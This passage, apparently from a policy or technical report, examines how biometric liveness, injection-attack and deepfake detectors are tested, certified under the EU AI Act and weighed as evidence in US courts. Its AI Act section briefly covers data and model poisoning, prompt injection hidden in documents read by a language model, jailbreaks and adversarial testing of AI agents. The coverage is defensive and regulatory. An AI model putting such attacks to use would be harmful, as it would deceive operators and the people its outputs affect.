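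The other test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, took place in 2025 and covered six active and twelve passive systems. Homeland Security set a pass mark and a stricter goal for each measure. The measures were the two error rates, the time taken and, for active systems, user satisfaction. The trade publication Biometric Update summarises the results in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*:

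| | Active systems | Passive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 6 | 12 |
| Met the pass mark for genuine users | 2 | 8 |
| Met the pass mark for attacks | 3 | 1 |

Most passive systems rarely rejected genuine users but missed too many attacks. The exception was Paravision's, which missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Among the active systems, one from Idemia Public Security passed on every measure. It missed 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users, just inside the 5% limit, and its transactions took 23 seconds on average. Another active system stopped every attack but narrowly failed because it rejected about 6% of genuine users. A buyer more worried about fraud than lost customers might still prefer it.

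An average error rate can hide differences between users as well as between attacks. Paravision reports that Homeland Security found higher error rates among older users for some of the active systems.

Homeland Security published the results under code names, so companies with good results had an obvious reason to identify themselves. Incode reported the second-lowest miss rate among passive systems, but only Paravision's system met the pass mark for attacks, so Incode's must have failed it. Biometric Update's summary doesn't identify results for either of the two FIDO-certified products above, so it doesn't show whether a certified product was among those that failed.

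The attacks in the rally fell into three classes of difficulty. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, the vendor Aware reports that its active system stopped every attack in classes A and B, and that its passive system stopped every attack in class C, the hardest to mount. If those lists are complete, the passive system stopped all the elaborate attacks but missed some simple ones. That is plausible, since a mask that takes weeks to make may leave obvious traces in a picture. Attack-potential ratings measure how much effort an attack takes, not how hard it is to detect, so a laboratory can't skip the simple attacks because a detector has stopped the difficult ones.

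Results also vary from one test to the next. Idemia's system caught every attack in a predecessor test, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, but that result didn't predict the 3.3% in the rally. The difference doesn't prove that the product got worse, because both the software and the attacks may have changed.

### Video injection and the gap in scope

A FIDO laboratory tests presentation attacks, such as a fraudster holding a tablet that plays a deepfake up to a phone, but not video injection attacks, in which the fraudster feeds the deepfake into the system behind the camera. A vendor can therefore have a genuine certificate that covers deepfakes and still be vulnerable to injected ones.

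The gap arose because remote checks use the customer's own phone or computer. An attacker may therefore control both the camera and its connection, which the operator controls at a border gate. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics explain in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* that injection is also easier to repeat at scale. A mask has to be held up to a camera each time, but software that gets false footage into one session can do the same in thousands.

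Under version 4.1 of the FIDO requirements, the vendor must document its protections against injection and replayed footage, and the laboratory checks only that the documentation meets the requirement. The FIDO Alliance notes that future versions may include attempts by the laboratory to break through these protections.

CEN, a European standards body, published the technical specification CEN/TS 18099 in 2024, ahead of the international standard based on it, ISO/IEC 25456, which is due in 2027. The CEN specification covers injection attacks and leaves presentation attacks to the older standards. Another European standard, ETSI 119 461, already makes injection testing mandatory for remote identity checks. In the United States, NIST added injection attack detection to its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, and the certification body Kantara has updated its criteria to match, according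 to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the CEN specification in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

The April 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 25456 describes a very different test from FIDO's. It has three levels:

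| | Basic | Substantial | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of false footage | none | at least 10 | at least 15 |
| Ways of injecting it | none | at least 2 | at least 3 |
| Effort | self-assessment, or 2 to 3 person-days | 25 person-days | at least 30 person-days |
| Successful attacks that fail the product | no attack test | rated up to "moderate" | rated up to "high" |

If an attack gets through once and the evaluator can repeat it at least once, the product has a vulnerability. Whether the product fails depends on the attack's rating, and the laboratory doesn't calculate a miss rate. According to Hughes, an expert interviewed for Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025), biometrics specialists ask how likely an attack is to succeed, while IT security specialists ask whether they got in.

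The yes-or-no rule suits injection because a program can try again automatically, so a 5% success rate may be as good as 100%. The rate does matter for a mask, since every attempt takes effort and risks discovery. The disadvantage of the rule is that a pass comes with no number, so an insurer can't derive an expected loss from a finding that nobody got in during 25 person-days.

The draft is stricter than the FIDO test in one respect. The vendor and the evaluator agree on a security target, a document that describes the product and the threats it should resist. At the two upper levels, the laboratory must also use types of footage and injection methods that the security target doesn't directly list. The vendor therefore can't prepare for the exact test, and part of it resembles a test on held-out attacks.

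The time limit may let vulnerable products pass. The 25 person-days at the middle level include writing the security target, preparing the footage and writing the report. Suppose an expert would need more than 25 days to discover an attack (10 points for time and 5 for skill), but a layperson could then repeat it in an afternoon with ordinary equipment (3 points). If the other factors score zero, the total is 18, which is only "basic". The product should fail, but the laboratory would probably not find the attack in time. Evaluators can reuse methods that worked on earlier products, but the first product with a new weakness may well pass.

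The draft also lets a laboratory skip producing false footage if the evaluator can't get any footage into the system within the allotted time. The product then passes because it blocked the route, without being tested on whether it would recognise a deepfake. If someone later finds a new route, the certificate provides no evidence that the product would detect the false footage. A report should therefore say which of the two defences the laboratory tested, and a cautious buyer could ask for a further test in which the vendor deliberately lets footage in.

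The requirements for genuine users are loose. The laboratory must run at least 300 legitimate transactions, and the false-positive rate must match the figure in the security target, with a recommended maximum of 15%. A product that rejects one genuine customer in seven could therefore pass. Vendors can do far better, at least in the laboratory. iProov (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 1.3% in its evaluation under the European specification. On 300 transactions, that would be four rejections, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

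ISO and IEC are also considering a separate standard for deepfakes, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, which would set out how to test and report how well a biometric system detects them. Until such a standard exists, a buyer who wants protection from deepfakes needs two test results for the same software version, one for footage shown to the camera and one for footage that bypasses the camera and is fed directly into the software.

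## The EU AI Act: certifying that an AI system resists attack

The European Union's AI Act requires the AI systems it classes as high-risk to resist attack. Unlike the FIDO Alliance's tests for face checks, the Act has no numerical pass mark, and most providers will assess their own systems. A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

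### What Article 15 requires

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, while cybersecurity means withstanding people who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to declare the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. For example, if a prompt filter misses most instructions hidden in e-mails, the provider of a high-risk system that depends on it should declare this.

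The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the passage on attacks. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- data poisoning, in which attackers manipulate the training data;
- model poisoning, in which they manipulate pre-trained components;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting private training data;
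- model flaws.

The detectors in the earlier sections mainly address the third item. The list doesn't name prompt injections or jailbreaks, although both can be inputs designed to make a model make a mistake.

Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. The provider chooses these thresholds, which are pass marks for the test, not the scores at which a detector raises an alarm. Leaving the number out of the law makes sense because a required detection rate of 95% would mean little unless the law also specified the attacks. But it lets the provider choose both the attacks and the pass mark. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models, which earlier research on the Act had largely neglected.

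### Who assesses the system

Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The type of system determines who carries out the assessment.

| High-risk system | Assessor |
|---|---|
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I) | Whoever assesses the product under that law, which may be the manufacturer |
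| Biometric systems (Annex III) | An outside body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications and chooses to assess itself |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) | The provider |

The outside assessors are "notified bodies", testing organisations designated by national authorities. They can examine the training and test data, and must run their own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy them.

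Few detectors will get this scrutiny. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that notified bodies' work under Annex III currently concerns only biometrics, which it lists as remote identification, sorting people into categories and emotion recognition. Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a bank's selfie check. It also exempts AI that detects financial fraud from the rules on credit scoring. Many detectors therefore come under Article 15 only if they are part of some other high-risk system.

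### The draft cybersecurity standard

A harmonised standard turns the Act's general requirements into specific steps. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The citation also lets providers of biometric systems assess their own systems, so a system could meet a weak standard without any outside testing.

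In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, published *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, the draft standard meant to cover Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. For most types of attack, the draft groups measures under the Act's five verbs, from "prevent" to "control". It also fills a gap in the Act's list by defining direct and indirect prompt injection and including a section on threats to generative models. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

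The public sample shows only the headings of the clause on testing. These include relevant adversarial attacks, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. The heading on attackers' knowledge suggests that testers will have to state part of a threat model. No heading mentions attacks held out of training or attackers who adapt to the system, so the public material doesn't show whether the standard will require testing against either. The clause takes up about four pages, and the acceptance criteria share a page with four other headings, so they are unlikely to contain pass marks as detailed as the FIDO Alliance's.

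The draft uses the Act's definition of testing data, which requires an "independent evaluation" that confirms the expected performance. A provider could argue that a random split meets this definition, even though a detector tested that way has already trained on similar attacks.

National standards bodies began their enquiry into the draft on 7 May 2026. The German comment period closed on 15 July, according to DIN's German edition of the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The CEN and CENELEC catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date and lists the draft as not harmonised. Publication alone won't create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission still has to cite the standard.

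CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up work on AI standards by skipping the final vote after a positive enquiry and addressing any comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 follows this procedure, a request during the enquiry for held-out tests wouldn't change the first edition.

Some providers can meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. The system must satisfy that law, and its declaration of conformity must cover the Article 15 requirements. The provider still needs separate evidence of accuracy and robustness.

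### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk requirements because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The third and fourth rows below show the new dates for Article 15, as listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
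| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, a vendor that lawfully sells a single copy before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without a new assessment, provided the design stays the same. This gives vendors a reason not to redesign an ageing detector, because doing so could bring the whole system under Article 15.

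### A bank's loan system

Suppose a bank builds an AI system to assess consumers' loan applications and first uses it in 2028. A language model reads applicants' payslips and bank statements after a detector bought from a vendor has scored each document for forgery and hidden instructions. Staff check any document that scores above the threshold. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so Article 15 applies. The bank is the provider and assesses the system's compliance itself.

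The Act requires a technical file. The table applies the file's main items to the detector and shows what the bank has to decide for itself.

| The file must cover | For the detector | Left to the bank's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The system, its versions and outside components | Version, threshold and what happens to flagged documents | How much detail to demand from the vendor |
| Training and test data | Where the genuine and manipulated documents came from | Whether to test on forgery methods absent from training |
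| Test procedures, metrics and signed, dated reports | False-positive rate and detection rate | The pass marks, the number of attacks and whether to report each family separately |
| Cybersecurity measures | What limits the damage if the detector misses an attack | Which attacks are relevant, and whether testers should adapt to the detector |
| Limitations and foreseeable risks | Methods that get through, and applicants it often flags wrongly | What counts as foreseeable |
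| Standards applied, or the alternatives used | prEN 18282 or the bank's own approach | Whether an alternative is good enough |
| Planned changes and monitoring after release | Retraining schedule and the search for missed forgeries | How far performance may fall before the bank acts |

Suppose the bank receives 50,000 applications a year, each with one document, and 250 of these documents are manipulated. The detector catches 95% of manipulated documents on a random split, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 60% of those made with forgery methods left out of training. It would miss about 12 manipulated documents a year at the first detection rate and 100 at the second. Staff would have to check about 500 honest applicants a year in both cases.

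The Act doesn't specify which detection rate the bank must use to judge whether the system is good enough. If the bank knows about the 60%, it should record the weakness as a limitation. If it never ran the second test, it has no such result to record, although a supervisor could argue that the weakness was foreseeable. The supervisor, normally the national authority that oversees banks, can demand the file but doesn't have to approve it before the system goes into use.

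Much of the evidence will come from the detector's vendor. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement with the bank that gives it the information and technical access it needs to comply, and breaches can now lead to fines. This duty doesn't apply to suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, so a bank that downloads such a detector may have to do the testing itself.

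### What would reopen the assessment

The bank needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and affects compliance with the Act, or any change to the system's intended purpose. Replacing the detector would probably qualify if the new one let more attacks through. Even raising the threshold to reduce staff workload might qualify.

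If a system continues to learn, the provider can describe future changes in the original file, and those changes don't count as substantial modifications. A vague plan to retrain every month could then cover large changes in performance, because the best threshold can shift with each retraining, as it did for Shire and Kim. A sound plan would include a fixed test after each retraining and limit how far the false-positive and detection rates may move.

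A new attack doesn't trigger a new assessment, even if it defeats the detector every time, because the system itself hasn't changed. The bank must still monitor the system in use, correct it if it no longer complies and maintain an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. How much the monitoring reveals depends on how hard the bank looks for missed forgeries. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. prEN 18282 has a heading "life cycle triggers", so the standard may specify when to repeat tests.

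### Adversarial testing of general-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which normally include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks, using protocols that reflect the state of the art. The article doesn't specify how many testers or queries are needed, or how many attacks may succeed. A campaign like Anthropic's could count towards this duty even if it found a universal jailbreak, provided the company also dealt with the risk.

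Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand the records of this testing. If the records are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can also evaluate the model and request access to its API or source code. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and they could run an adaptive test instead of relying on the company's report.

The 2026 amendments also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of many AI systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, built the underlying general-purpose model. The Office's staff can inspect premises, copy records and order access to the systems. They can't use these powers to enforce Article 15 until the high-risk requirements apply.

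### AIUC-1, a voluntary scheme

In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that includes regular retesting. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, outside auditors check the vendor's controls, while AIUC tests the agent repeatedly and issues the certificate. BSI is one of the auditors. Another, Sensiba, reports that an agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before it gets a certificate. As with any benchmark, the number of prompts matters less than how many independent attack methods they represent.

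AIUC retests agents every quarter between annual audits, according to Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. A retest can show that a new attack works even if the agent hasn't changed. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results. Buyers should also check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, because the vendor decides what to submit.

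AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Vendors choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would fall on their own insurance business. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the losses AIUC would bear. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few testers can create false confidence across many firms at once.

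Providers also pay for outside assessments under the AI Act, and they normally choose the notified body. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission instead assigns the testing to a notified body when a high-risk system falls under the AI Office and needs an outside assessment. The provider still pays, but because it doesn't choose the tester, a lenient tester can't count on it for repeat business.

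## Deepfake detectors as evidence in court

A court may have to judge a detector that no certifier has tested. National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* gives an example in which someone e-mails the police threatening voicemails from a former partner. The original phone is gone, and the defendant claims the recordings are deepfakes made by software that cloned his voice. Suppose his lawyer runs them through a commercial deepfake detector, which returns "86% fake". The judge then has to decide whether the jury may hear the score.

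### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

In US federal courts, Rule 702 governs expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

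To decide whether a method is reliable, judges use factors from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* lists four of them: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, and whether the relevant scientists widely accept it. The decision also mentions standards for applying the method. No single factor determines whether evidence is admissible.

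A detector tested only on older generators (the programs that make the fakes) does well on the first factor, because anyone with recordings of known origin can test it. But Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) raises the question of whether such a test covers the algorithm, the training data or the whole system. For a detector, the answer should include the version and the threshold.

Peer review of an older benchmark shows that other researchers examined that experiment. Drug & Device Law Blog argues that a credible review of an AI system also needs access to its code, parameters and training data. But many of the most capable detection tools are proprietary, and their creators are reluctant to reveal their methods, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

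Written standards would specify which copy of a recording to submit, which threshold to use and when to report no conclusion. Without them, an expert can make those choices after seeing the score. Kennedys' *86% fake* warns that a court may reject a proprietary detector that gives a confidence score but no record of how it calculated the score.

It is hard to claim that scientists accept detectors as reliable for current fakes. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo* reports that Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, told federal rulemakers in October 2026 that there would probably be no scientific way to detect AI-generated images in the future.

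A detector's error rate matters most, because it determines how much a score should change anyone's mind. A test measures that rate only for the fakes that existed at the time, so the rate for a voice cloner released after the test is unknown.

### What a score is worth

The "86%" is not the probability that the voicemails are fake, for the reasons that apply to any detector's score. What matters is how much more often the detector flags fakes than genuine recordings. If d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, then

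odds of a fake after a flag = odds before × d/f

odds of a fake after a clean result = odds before × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

The table uses invented rates to show how these factors change with the recording.

| Recording | d | f | A flag multiplies the odds of a fake by | A clean result divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known generator, original file | 90% | 2% | 45 | 9.8 |
| New generator, original file | 30% | 2% | 15 | 1.4 |
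| Known generator, compressed copy | 70% | 15% | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| New generator, compressed copy | 20% | 15% | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Suppose the other evidence suggests a 20% chance that the voicemails are fake. A flag raises that to 92% with the rates in the first row, but to only 25% with those in the last row.

The two sides therefore need different evidence. A defendant who relies on a flag must show above all that the detector rarely flags genuine voicemails that passed through the same phones and e-mail programs. A prosecutor who relies on a clean result must show that the detector catches most fakes from any generator the defendant's enemies could have used, including generators newer than the detector. The prosecutor's task is harder, because a laboratory can collect as many genuine voicemails as it likes but can't collect fakes from a generator it doesn't know about.

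### How detectors do on fakes from outside the laboratory

The best-known test of this kind, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), uses fakes that circulated in 2024, gathered from social media and from users of a deepfake detection platform. The collection also includes genuine material, and in total it contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUROC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A 50% drop from an AUROC near 1 leaves about 0.5, which is what random scores would give.

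Commercial detectors and detectors that the researchers trained further on part of the new collection did better, but neither group matched human forensic analysts. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which reviews such tests, notes that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

Accuracy combines a detector's two error rates, so it is not enough for a court. On a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine recordings, a detector that flags 2% of genuine recordings and misses 20% of fakes is 89% accurate. A detector that flags 20% of genuine recordings and misses 2% of fakes has the same accuracy. But a flag from the first multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by 40, and a flag from the second multiplies them by only 4.9. An expert should therefore report both error rates at the threshold used in the case, since neither can be determined from accuracy or AUROC alone.

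The fall in AUROC doesn't measure the effect of new generators alone. The 2024 collection also differs from older benchmarks in its languages and websites, and probably in how often people had copied and compressed the files. People tend to submit a recording to a detection platform when they already doubt it, so the collection may contain unusually difficult cases. It is therefore a reasonable guide to disputed evidence but a poor one to ordinary recordings. The collection is also old by late 2026. A current test would freeze the detector before a generator's release and then run it on that generator's output, as in the time-split tests of malware scanners.

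Other tests have had similar results. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports that leading detectors did little better than chance on one collection of images that had fooled people. In another benchmark, from the identity-checking company Sumsub, simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors. A forger may make such changes on purpose, but they also happen when anyone forwards a video through a messaging app.

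Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, has been building a free detector for Canadian courts. In The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026), Grossman explains that social media sites compress images and usually strip out the data recorded with them, such as the time and the camera. By the time of a trial, the original may no longer exist. The team's detector runs several algorithms, which vote on whether a file is AI-made. Grossman tried it on real disputes twice, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful. Two attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but a detector that often gives no answer is less likely to mislead a jury than one that always produces a number.

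For the voicemails, an expert could test the detector directly by recording several hundred genuine messages, making cloned ones with current software, sending them all through the same kinds of phones and e-mail accounts, and scoring them at a threshold fixed beforehand. If the detector flagged none of 300 genuine messages, its false-positive rate on similar recordings would be below 1% with 95% confidence. The detection rate would apply only to the generators tested.

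### What courts learned from fingerprints and bullets

Judges dealt with forensic methods whose error rates were untested long before deepfakes. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology examined methods such as matching fingerprints, bite marks and bullets. The council asked for studies in which many examiners compare many samples without knowing which ones match. It wanted more than one group to run these studies, with no stake in the outcome and with the analysis fixed in advance. It also wanted juries to hear the upper 95% confidence bound on the false-positive rate, not just the observed rate.

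| Study | False matches | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Cartridge cases, Ames Laboratory | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

The council accepted fingerprint matching as valid, with a substantial false-positive rate. It didn't accept firearms matching, because only one suitable study existed.

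These rates exclude comparisons that the examiners called inconclusive. In the firearms study, examiners gave 735 inconclusive answers about samples from different guns. Including them in the total would reduce the false-positive rate from 1.5% to 1.0% without any additional correct answers. A detector like Grossman's, which can return no result, raises the same issue, so the expert should report how many test recordings had that outcome.

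The council also limited each finding to the range of conditions that the studies covered. For software that interprets mixtures of several people's DNA, it found good evidence only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed such software in *United States v. Gissantaner*, where the defendant's alleged share was about 7%. Researchers had published more validation studies by then, so the range can widen, but only with further testing. For a deepfake detector, the range would depend on the generators, type of recording, language and amount of compression tested.

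Prosecutors and forensic examiners objected strongly. In a 2021 statement, the US Department of Justice rejected the idea that only studies meeting all of the council's criteria could validate a method. It also argued that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case. Courts have mostly continued to admit fingerprint and firearms evidence, but some have restricted what examiners may claim. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that an examiner shouldn't have told the jury, without qualification, that bullets came from the defendant's gun.

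The objection about differences between examiners is weaker for a detector, because one version of the software normally gives the same file the same score whoever runs it. But detectors need more frequent testing than fingerprint examiners do. A 2024 study of deepfake detectors can be out of date as soon as a better generator appears, while a 2011 fingerprint study is still useful because people's fingerprints don't change to defeat examiners.

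### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies if an expert relies on the detector. It may not apply if the defendant's lawyer has an assistant who knows nothing about the software print out the result. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who merely pressed a button. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

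Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a human witness would have been expert testimony. The Advisory Committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

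The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, many of which objected to the word "machine". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it would cover a computer printout. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, doubted that courts would apply the rule only to the systems the committee had in mind. It feared that routine evidence, such as location data and surveillance footage, would have to pass a new test. Others warned that poorer litigants couldn't afford technical experts, or that their opponents would use the hearings to cause delay. NACDL (2026), the criminal defence lawyers' association, asked the committee to pause before adopting the rule.

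Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage this practice by giving it a formal route. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that current law already allows it. Her reply addresses that fear well, but not the complaint about cost. A defendant who can't afford an expert could no longer offer a detector's score, while a prosecutor with a laboratory still could.

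In May 2026 the Advisory Committee rewrote the rule. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" and requires the party offering the evidence to give notice and, ordinarily, to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

The draft note lists questions for the judge, and most of them bear directly on a deepfake detector:

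- Does the training data represent the people or material in this case?
- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case?
- What records does the system keep, and can someone else reproduce the result?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and can the opposing party get access to it?
- Does the opposing party know enough about how and why it works?

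A detector tested only on older generators would do poorly on the second question. According to the note, if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge would probably exclude the result in most cases, unless validation studies show a low error rate. Many detectors are neural networks whose scores nobody can fully explain, so their admission would depend on those studies.

The Advisory Committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to recommend the rule, according to its report to the Standing Committee, which reviews its proposals. It wanted to hear from technical experts first, and the revised text would need another round of public comment. National Law Review instead describes the Standing Committee as sending the rule back for revision in June 2026.

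Those experts appeared at the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software and that the committee appeared split, but it mentions no vote. In early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project. For now, a detector's score offered without an expert still falls into the gap.

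### Draft Rule 901(c)

Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as the detector's score. Rule 901 governs the authenticity of the voicemails themselves. The party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice is usually enough, although a good clone could fool that witness too.

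Draft Rule 901(c) would add two steps for suspected deepfakes. First, the party challenging a recording must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that somebody fabricated it with generative AI. If they do, the party offering the recording must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The second step is stricter than the current rule because the committee thinks anyone can now make deepfakes cheaply and jurors find them harder to spot.

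Merely claiming that a recording is a deepfake would not be enough for the first step. The draft doesn't specify whether a detector's score would be enough. Judges deciding preliminary questions are generally not bound by the rules of evidence, so a score too weak to put before a jury might still persuade a judge to open an inquiry.

This creates an incentive to shop around. If ten detectors each flag 5% of genuine recordings, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a particular genuine recording is

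1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

Real detectors make some of the same errors, so the true figure would be lower, but a lawyer can also raise it by trying different copies of the recording. A judge should therefore ask for the results from every detector and every copy the party tried. Otherwise the first step would exclude few challenges except those from people who hadn't looked for a helpful score.

The committee has held the draft in reserve since 2025 so it can act quickly if courts start to need it. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, 15 of 931 judges reported a case where a party challenged evidence as a deepfake. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, said in October that courts had not yet seen many of the cases that commentators predicted.

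However, the survey counts only challenges, so a convincing deepfake that nobody questions wouldn't appear in it. One survey response revealed a related danger. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an informant gave the US government fabricated recordings that led to a person's indictment in Texas. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed them.

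Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a deeper objection to relying on the existing rules, which is that they assume judges and jurors can tell real recordings from synthetic ones, or at least recognise when they can't. The opposite concern is that a new rule would give guilty people an easy way to cast doubt on genuine evidence, which lawyers call the "liar's dividend". The first step in 901(c) responds to that concern, and judges can already stop lawyers from suggesting without evidence that no recording can be trusted.

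### What courts have done so far

In the best-documented disputes, courts have relied on witnesses and circumstances instead of detectors. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the recording device. The defendant's lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld its admission. If a detector had flagged the video, the defence would have had some evidence of alteration, and the court would have had to consider how often the detector flags genuine videos.

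In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a Californian judge identified fake videos without any software. According to Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026), the people in them spoke in a monotone, and their mouths didn't match their words. The judge dismissed the case permanently, but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate many other exhibits that also seemed suspect. Inspection by eye and ear works for crude fakes, but will catch fewer fakes as generators improve.

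Mitchell, who surveyed the American cases, calls the rulings "staggeringly inconsistent". In one of those cases, *Huang v. Tesla*, the company refused to confirm that a video of Elon Musk was genuine because he was a likely target for deepfakes. The judge objected that any famous person could then disown recorded statements.

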